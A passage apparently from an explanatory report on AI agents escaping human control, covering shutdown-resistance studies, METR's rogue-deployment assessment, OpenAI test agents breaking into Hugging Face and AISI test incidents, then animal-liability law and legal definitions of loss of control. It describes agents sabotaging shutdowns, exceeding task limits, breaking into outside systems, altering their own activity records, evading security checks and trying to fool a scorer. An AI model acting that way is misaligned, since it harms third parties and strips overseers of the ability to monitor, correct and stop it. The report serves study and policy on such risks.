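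The agent doesn't have to make this calculation, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward before. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In some tasks, the intended tools were missing or broken, and agents that got into parts of the system they weren't meant to use received a reward for finishing. In one training run, such probing became more common over time.

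### Shutdown experiments in 2025

In May 2025 Palisade Research reported that in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's model o3 disabled a shutdown that it had been instructed to allow. The model was solving simple maths problems when it received a warning that the computer would soon shut down, and in those seven runs it carried on working.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. News coverage had presented the resistance as self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that the shutdown did, the models stopped resisting.

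Palisade then tested more models with more versions of the instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that clearer wording changed how often models resisted, but that some still resisted after an explicit instruction not to interfere. In the worst case, a model sabotaged the shutdown in 97% of runs. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing text where an operator would normally put it.

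Ambiguity explains much, but not all, of the original result. The cause matters less to an owner than to someone studying the model's psychology, because a model that misjudges which instruction takes priority still keeps running after the owner tries to stop it. The experiments used an artificial task and models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

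### METR's search for rogue deployments

A set of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without anyone there knowing is more serious than an agent that delays a shutdown by a few minutes, because the company has large computers, unreleased models and the means to train new ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines this possibility and defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

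The newsletter agent wouldn't count as evading control, even when no one is watching it, because the publisher started it. It would count if it started a second copy of itself without her knowledge.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR combined this with its own tests, published documents and an exercise in which testers looked from the inside for weaknesses in safeguards.

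METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards). A rogue deployment needs all three, so a very capable agent that never attempts one is harmless in this respect, as is a badly behaved agent that a monitor always catches.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It did not claim that any such deployment had occurred. It expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding that they could not be made highly robust was likely to become outdated first. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

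The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they had considerable influence over its contents. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR pointed out redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

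### The attack on Hugging Face

About four months after METR's assessment window closed, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

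On 12 May 2026, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it on an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and replied, and agents began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed some of this around that time.

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service. A security alert the next day led responders to the ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call staff advised them that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept going until the service collapsed under the load on 4 July. Responders then found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

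By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started another message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model trained for persistence. Most of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the safeguards that customers get.

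One agent took over notes from an earlier agent with the same task, assigned work to others, and had some of them recruit volunteers for risky experiments. Early on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, one ran its own commands there. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

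Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and had a cloud provider cut them off from an outside machine they were using. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

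At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

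By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but it found one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Why the dates differ

Accounts of the incident give different start dates because they begin with different events. OpenAI traces the message board to May, although its list of events also includes a file that an agent wrote to the shared service on 20 April. It asked Wijk and colleagues to examine the period from the first administrator access on 26 June to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the activity inside OpenAI continued until at least 19 July.

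OpenAI says the main board began at about 16:00 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say about 23:00. They probably mean different entries, because Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that made trial entries for seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

The alert came on 19 July and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, but people at OpenAI had seen something wrong before either date. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The detection delay was a little over eight days from the first theft of data at Hugging Face, or 22 days from the June alert that responders traced to the message board. The June alert reached people who had the power to act, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the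 board or grasp what it meant.

### How much control OpenAI had

The same scale from 0 to 2 that rated the five newsletters can rate OpenAI's control over these agents. The scores are again judgements.

| Period in 2026 | Observability | Steerability | Interruptibility | Attributability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 6 July | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 to 18 July | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 July | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
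| 20 to 29 July | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Observability was partial in June because alerts reached staff who didn't see their importance. It fell to 0 while the agents were attacking Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing. It stayed below 2 even in the last period because OpenAI was still finding running versions of the model.

The steerability scores are the least certain. The agents' instructions limited them to one specific flaw in the target program, and hundreds of agents disregarded that limit. But nobody seems to have given a running agent a new order, so telling the agents to leave Hugging Face alone might have worked. Some agents did give up a plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected that it was social engineering, meaning tricking a person into granting access.

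OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, which would justify a 2 for interruptibility if doing so would also have ended their effects. But by 11 July the agents had programs running on Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI couldn't switch those programs off. Attributability during the attack gets a 1 because Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies didn't connect that name with OpenAI's agents until a week after the attack.

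OpenAI says that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and an alert alone may not be enough, since staff who responded to the June alerts saw the activity and let it continue. The new rules address this weakness more directly, because responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

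### What the agents were hiding from

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no model has ever solved. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce a correct final answer for any task without doing the work. They didn't rely on this method, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their records and disqualify them.

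OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July and passed. Instead they spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how that scorer worked. An automatic classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records.

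The agents evaded control in the sense that they acted to avoid detection. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents altered part of the record of their own actions, though all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Agents also worked around automatic security checks at both companies and gave malicious files harmless descriptions.

The agents seem to have paid much less attention to people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human notice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But none of the agents alerted a human, though between three and six considered it and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

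There is little evidence of self-preservation either. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents apparently took it for a technical fault and waited. Since nobody ordered them to stop during the attack, the incident doesn't show whether they would have resisted shutdown.

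It wasn't clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for them to run. But it came close by 19 July. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and six software workloads that agents had created. Any of those workloads would have been a small rogue deployment if it had contained a running model.

All these findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. The records were too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

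OpenAI emphasises that customers' agents run with safeguards that these agents lacked. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the production instructions and harness. If that result holds up, the incident is poor evidence of how often customers' agents will break into infrastructure, but better evidence of what happens when a developer tests its strongest models without safeguards, which developers do regularly.

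### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident less than a week after OpenAI announced the link to Hugging Face. AISI says in its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, that agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

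Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) on two challenges. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and agents on GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Because the actions were concentrated in a few runs, counting all 19 as separate failures would exaggerate how often agents acted without authorization. The counts for the two models are comparable only if both made a similar number of attempts under the same conditions.

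The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI's *Incident Report* describes them as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's agents therefore had to infer their limits, whereas OpenAI's agents had ignored a written one. A newsletter agent would be in the same position as AISI's if the publisher told it to investigate a shipping line without telling it not to break into the company's email.

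On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and ended the tests. It had taken up to three days to detect the problem, compared with more than eight for OpenAI. AISI had chosen to give its agents internet access, so it had more reason to watch the traffic.

AISI reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and said they were more severe than it had anticipated. "Potentially" is the right word as long as error and evasion remain hard to tell apart. AISI could learn more by rerunning the same challenges with an explicit ban on touching outside systems and telling only some of the agents that it was monitoring their traffic. It would have to use a simulated internet to avoid involving real companies.

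## Stray, feral and wild animals as a comparison

People often describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face as having escaped, like zoo animals. The newsletter agent whose publisher has disappeared is more like a stray dog. Lawyers take such comparisons seriously because courts have centuries of experience with animals, which, like agents, move around on their own, do damage that nobody intended, and cannot be sued.

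### What the four words mean

Biologists distinguish taming, which changes one animal, from domestication, which changes a population over many generations of breeding, until even the young take easily to people. A hand-raised wolf may accept people, but its cubs will be as wary as other wolf cubs. A stray is a domestic animal that has lost its keeper. A feral animal descends from domestic ones but lives and breeds without people. If a lost cat has kittens in a barn and they grow up avoiding humans, the cat is a stray and the kittens are feral. A wild animal belongs to a kind that people never domesticated.

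The law classifies animals more by kind than by individual history, so it still treats a pet wolf that has never bitten anyone as a wolf, and a feral dog as a dog. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the relevant parts of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. The Restatement defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The *Animals Act 1971*, which covers England and Wales, has a similar category called a dangerous species. Fully grown animals of the species must be likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do must be likely to be severe. The species must also not be commonly domesticated in the British Islands, so a camel can be legally dangerous in England even though people in other countries have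 kept camels for thousands of years.

| Animal | Closest AI agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, with a keeper | Supervised, or unsupervised but owned | An owner can change an agent's behaviour overnight |
| Stray | Unwatched, or ownerless because the owner has gone | An unwatched agent still has an owner on paper |
| Feral | Ownerless, paying its own bills and starting other agents | Somebody still supplies the computers |
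| Wild | Created by another agent and never owned | People trained the model it runs on |

The table has no row for agents that evade control, because evasion is a behavior, and even a pet dog may run from its owner. The last row is the weakest match because people trained every model now in use. Strictly speaking, no agent belongs to a kind that was never domesticated, and most agents that writers call wild are closer to feral.

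### Who pays for the damage

The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, even if the owner was careful. vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) quotes an 1857 Missouri decision that took the rule from the English judge Matthew Hale. Under that rule, the owner keeps such animals "at his peril" and must pay if they escape, however diligently he confined them. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, gives the usual justification, that the owner exposes other people to an abnormal risk.

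Under the Restatement, the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if she knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. The harm must also result from those tendencies. People call this the one-bite rule because an owner often finds out from a dog's first bite. Before then, a victim usually has to prove that the owner was careless.

The newsletter agent's first false bankruptcy story would be the equivalent of an animal's first bite. Once the shipping line complained, the publisher would know that the agent tended to invent bankruptcies, and she would be liable for the harm from the next one however carefully she had tried to prevent it. She wouldn't automatically be liable if the agent broke into a port's computers, because she had no reason to expect that. But the American rules cover physical harm, and the shipping line lost money,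 so legislators would have to extend the rules before they could help most victims of software.

The Animals Act sets three conditions for liability when an animal doesn't belong to a dangerous species. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. That likelihood must come from characteristics that animals of its species don't normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about those characteristics. Judges have called the wording "oracular and opaque" and "grotesque", according to Deka Chambers (2021), a group of barristers.

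Despite its faults, the phrase about particular circumstances suits AI agents. An agent may behave well until it gets a task it can't do, just as a gentle dog may bite only when it is guarding puppies. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board were ones no model had solved. Under a rule like this, an owner who knew about that pattern of behavior couldn't defend herself by saying her agent was normally harmless.

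The Act also counts what an employee in charge of the animal knew. If the same rule applied to AI, OpenAI would have been on notice from late June, when its staff saw the message board and let the test continue. It wouldn't matter that the company's leaders had not yet understood the problem.

Some laws also require owners to report escapes. Under *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 822.110*, the owner of a dangerous wild animal in Texas must report an escape immediately to the police and the agency that registers such animals, and pay the full cost of recapturing it. OpenAI, by contrast, took 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Services Australia about it. An AI company may need time to work out what happened, but so may an animal's owner, who must report the escape before knowing how it happened.

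### Who owns an animal that gets away

A stray dog still belongs to its owner, but ownership of a wild animal is generally only "qualified" and lasts while the owner keeps the animal under control. If a captive deer jumps the fence and stays away, it belongs to nobody. A pigeon that flies off each morning remains its owner's property because it habitually returns each evening.

An agent that checks in every day for instructions resembles the pigeon in its habit of returning, and a missed check-in would be an early sign that its owner is losing control of it. But the habit is weaker evidence of control over an agent than over a pigeon, because an agent evading control could keep checking in on time while doing something else elsewhere.

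A dispute over fish may be the closest case to an agent on a rented server. Borwick Development Solutions owned land with enclosed fishing lakes and defaulted on its loan in 2016. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, receivers sold the land to Clear Water Fisheries for £625,000 under a contract that didn't specifically deal with the fish, and Borwick then claimed more than £1.1 million for them. It won at first but lost in the Court of Appeal (*Borwick Development Solutions Ltd v Clear Water Fisheries Ltd*, 2020). The barrister O'Grady explains that Borwick could have moved or sold the fish before the receivers sold the land, but afterwards it had no right to enter the land and fetch them.

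A publisher who lost her hosting account would be in a similar position, with an agent running on a machine she could no longer reach. She would probably keep her legal rights in the software, since no court has classed software as a wild animal, and she might have a backup copy. But neither the rights nor the backup would let her stop the agent. As with the fish, the practical advice is to move the agent or shut it down before giving up access.

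Anyone who wants to own an unowned wild animal has to capture it. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds on Long Island when Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed the fox and carried it off. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided that Post had no claim, because pursuit alone doesn't create ownership. A hunter could gain ownership without touching the animal, by mortally wounding it and continuing the chase or by trapping it so that it couldn't escape, because either would deprive it of its natural liberty and bring it under "certain control". The majority wanted a clear rule because it thought that giving rights to whoever first saw or chased an animal would cause endless quarrels.

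Justice Livingston dissented. He wanted a rule that encouraged people to hunt foxes, because foxes killed poultry, and he doubted that anyone would keep hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end of a day's chase. He would have awarded the fox to a pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

The same disagreement would arise over a bounty for a harmful ownerless agent. Suppose a researcher spends six weeks tracing the agent to a server, and the cloud company then switches it off in a minute. Under the majority's rule, the company would get the whole bounty, and researchers might stop looking. Livingston's rule would reward the search but lead to disputes about who was close enough to stopping the agent. Since a bounty can be split, the authority could pay one part for finding the agent and another for stopping it.

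The majority's test of capture also suits software better than Fagan's proposed test, possession of the code, because copying the code leaves the original free to act. Under the majority's test, a finder would have captured an agent only once it couldn't act without her permission.

Liability follows different rules from ownership. Under the Animals Act, an animal's last keeper remains its keeper until someone else takes over that role, even if the last keeper no longer owns it. But a person who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or to return it to its owner doesn't become its keeper by doing so.

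Both rules would be useful for AI agents. An owner who renounced her agent to avoid paying for its mistakes would stay liable until someone else took it over. A cloud company could freeze the agent to prevent more false stories without becoming liable for it. A finder who kept the agent for its income would be liable for what it did from then on, while the previous owner would stay liable for earlier claims. The rules help less if the last keeper was a company that has dissolved, because nobody is left to pay.

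English law sets a timetable for dealing with stray horses. Since 2015, a landowner who finds a horse on her land without permission can detain it if she notifies the police within 24 hours, and also the owner if she knows who that is. While she has the horse, she must feed it and take reasonable care of it. The owner can reclaim it by paying for its keep and the damage it did to the land. If nobody does so within 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, the landowner owns the horse and may sell it or have it destroyed.

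A cloud company could follow similar steps with an agent that seemed to have no owner. It would suspend the agent, preserve its files, notify a public register and wait. An owner who came forward would have to settle any claims for damage before getting the agent back, so the shipping line might recover some money. Four working days would be too short for a publisher on holiday, but the company could wait a month because a suspended agent doesn't need to be fed.

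### Dogs, pythons and wolves as models for AI

Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better model for robots than humans are, because people have long used animals for work, war and company without expecting them to replace humans or bear moral responsibility.

Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, applies the liability rules for wild and domestic animals to AI. He imagines a farmer's pet, Fang, that kills two of a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the farmer pays even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may get nothing unless Fang had been violent before. Scherer suggests treating risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, as wild animals, and harmless or well-tested ones as domestic animals. A good safety record could thus move an AI system into the domestic category, although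 a wolf remains legally wild however tame it is.

*The First Byte Rule* (Nichols, 2024), a student note for the William & Mary Business Law Review, proposes applying the liability rules for animals, particularly dogs, to AI systems in general. Businesses could then foresee what they might have to pay, and courts could work from existing decisions. This predictability depends on knowing what behavior is normal, though. A court can find out how Labradors usually behave, but developers replace their models every few months, so the court may never have a settled idea of how an agent running on a new model should behave.

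Stone and Stone use the example of Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades, where pet owners and breeders probably released the first ones. The pythons have since multiplied, and Stone and Stone cite research that raccoon and opossum numbers there have fallen by 99%. Pythons are wild rather than feral, because nobody ever domesticated them, so strict liability for wild animals could have applied to the people who released them. This hasn't helped Florida, because the state doesn't know who those people were.

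Stone and Stone concentrate on what to do before an AI-driven robot gets loose. They would license inventors, manufacturers and the keepers of high-risk machines, and tag each machine. Licence fees would be higher for kinds of machine that are harder to catch, and would later pay for bounties. An agency would decide which machines hunters could target. They would also have manufacturers use parts that wear out, because a machine, unlike an animal, may not die of old age. For software agents, credentials that expire would have much the same effect.

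Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, developed the most recent version of the comparison with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", meaning their relationship to a responsible party or how much someone can control them.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
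|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount the airline didn't want to honour | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| Not domestic | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a man who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock expects true wolves to emerge once agents report to one another through thousands of layers and nobody can connect an action with a person. He treats "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task is over, as strays. His remedies include a digital collar that an agent would need to enter a banking site, and shops that let agents browse but not buy. He also suggests offering uncontrolled agents a legal status as a reason to follow the rules. Wolves are said to have domesticated themselves in a similar way, by behaving well at the edge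 of a village in return for food.

Weinstock says that the agent he compares to a fox had no owner and could no longer be controlled, but his description matches MJ Rathbun, which had an anonymous operator. By the operator's account, Rathbun was closer to a dog whose owner let it roam without a tag. A weakness of the scheme is that "domesticity" combines whether an agent has an owner, whether outsiders can find the owner and whether the owner can control the agent. Rathbun would score differently on each.

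Lior rejects the animal comparison altogether. She argues that the rules for wild and domestic animals will both usually lead to strict liability, so the distinction adds nothing. But the distinction matters the first time an agent does harm, because only the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable without prior warning that the animal is dangerous.

She also considers the classification arbitrary, because people programmed and trained every AI system, so all of them are in a sense domesticated, and because nobody can look inside one to find a "vicious propensity". The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because the owner of a domestic animal can be strictly liable even if the animal isn't vicious. A Texas court opinion on Justia (2015) quotes the Restatement's comment that abnormal dangerousness is enough. Testers can measure how often an agent deletes the wrong files even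 if they don't know why it does so.

Finally, Lior points out that animals have needs of their own, whereas people build AI systems to serve human purposes. She would treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer pays for harm the employee does at work. This seems right for an agent with a known principal. But an agent that has lost its principal has no employer to hold liable, and animal law may be more useful there because it has rules for strays.

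### Reservoirs and test environments

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, and English law has a rule about dangerous things that escape. A mill owner named Rylands had a reservoir built above old mineshafts, which turned out to connect with a mine that Fletcher was working. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861. Fletcher won his case even though Rylands hadn't known about the connection. Lord Blackburn held that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril, much as Hale had said of wild animals.

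UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers whether *Rylands v Fletcher* could apply to the Hugging Face attack if both companies were English. An agent that can conspire with others to break into computers seems likely to do mischief. Later decisions require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not how it would happen. The test for OpenAI would therefore be whether it could have foreseen that its agents might break into someone's systems, not which flaw they would use.

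The rule is hard to apply here because courts now treat it as a branch of private nuisance that applies to isolated escapes from land, and it isn't obvious that anything escaped in this sense. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands to other people's machines.

The blog's author sees a case for stricter liability, because a victim may be unable to show what went wrong inside an AI system. He still expects courts to rely on negligence, since most reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and each one makes the next easier to foresee. Negligence may well be enough for Hugging Face, because an independent investigation has published much of the evidence. A small company with only its own server logs would find negligence harder to prove.

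American law is less tied to land. Under the Restatement, a person is strictly liable for physical harm from an abnormally dangerous activity. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Lewis & Clark's students consider a farmer who burns off straw, knowing that such fires spread to neighbouring land about 10% of the time despite every reasonable precaution.

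AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of test runs, which is close to the farmer's rate, but its test conditions were deliberately permissive. A court would want to know how often agents still got out when the testers took every reasonable precaution. If they almost never did, testing wouldn't count as abnormally dangerous, and victims would have to prove that the testers were careless.

### Where the comparison breaks down

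Unlike a dog, an agent can harm many people at once, because 10,000 owners may be running copies of it on the same day. If each copy counts as a separate dog, there could be 10,000 first bites before every owner is on notice. The Animals Act would cause another problem, because it applies a test of whether an animal's characteristics are abnormal for its species. If every copy has the same fault, the fault is normal, and an owner could use that as a defence. The known-tendency rule can still work only if a report about one copy puts the owners of all the others on notice and courts compare the agent with other kinds of agent. Capturing an agent also has to mean gaining control of every copy.

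An agent's owner can often shut it down remotely, unlike the owner of a runaway horse. This makes it fairer to keep the last keeper liable for an agent than for an animal, since the agent's keeper may be able to end the danger with little effort. It is less clear who else should count as a keeper. The Animals Act includes anyone who has the animal in his possession, and a cloud company arguably possesses every agent on its servers. Strict liability for millions of agents the company doesn't know about would be excessive. A better rule would make the company a keeper only if it learned that an agent was dangerous and left it running.

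AI agents can conceal their faults in ways animals don't, such as by falsifying records or behaving better when they know what their owner checks. The owner may then never learn of an agent's dangerous tendency, and a liability rule that depends on the owner's knowledge would not help the people the agent harms. Strict liability for wild animals applies whether or not the owner knew of the danger, so a similar rule might suit any type of agent that testers have caught concealing what it did.

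**Dependence on a host.** A feral pig finds its own food, but even an ownerless agent needs a computer that belongs to somebody. Weinstock regards computing power and hardware as the only limit on the number of agents. The rules for detaining strays therefore work better for agents than for horses, because a host can suspend an agent without having to catch it. They would fail for an agent that could move to another host as soon as one suspended it.

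OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggested that the same model can be tame in one harness and dangerous in another. An animal's species doesn't change with its instructions, so the distinction between wild and domestic species doesn't work for models. Strict liability has to depend instead on how someone is using the model, as it does for abnormally dangerous activities. A company that switched off a model's safeguards for a test would be strictly liable, like a wolf's keeper, until it had restored the safeguards and stopped everything the agents had left running.

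## How laws and official reports define loss of control

It can be hard to tell whether people still control an AI model, and since 2025 legislators and expert panels have defined "loss of control" in different ways. Some definitions cover any agent that disobeys an instruction, while others cover only AI systems that nobody knows how to bring back under control. A few also determine when a company must report an incident to the government.

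### What the legal definitions trigger

The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...". It lists possible causes, such as a model deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

A company that signs the Code must always assess this risk for its most capable models, even before anything has gone wrong. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company estimates how likely and severe the risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

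In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who led the Code's drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for meeting obligations that the AI Act already imposes. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the kind of damage. According to the law firm BCLP, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. This clause doesn't cover a loss of control that hurts no one, however long it lasts. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must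 report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" also mentions control. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things, one of which is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

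A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes no injury or damage. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is excluded.

It is unclear whether this clause covers the July attack on Hugging Face. It might, because some of OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer isn't one of its controls and that small experiments with records didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's first anonymised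 summary is due in 2027.

Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. This is consistent with Fortune's report that no American law required the company to disclose the breach.

New York and Illinois use California's definitions almost word for word but give developers 72 hours to report. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended the state's RAISE Act, replacing an earlier version. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The current statute, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

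The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it is the first state law to require independent safety audits, which begin in 2028. A developer that fails to report an incident could face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The definitions in the signed law match those in the earlier engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

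Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much broader definition of loss of control in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It covers an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety limits without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues different goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It also covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote the definition in full.

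The mention of harm seems to apply only to that last case. If so, the newsletter agent would count as out of control whenever it wrote 600 words after the publisher had asked for 500. That would matter less than it sounds, because the bill wouldn't require anyone to report such incidents. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the definition triggers |
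|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, with voluntary signing | The developer assesses the risk and reduces it if it is unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer reports within 15 days if loss of control causes death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 | The same report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 | The same report within 72 hours |
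| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A bill | The Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood |

### Definitions in expert reports

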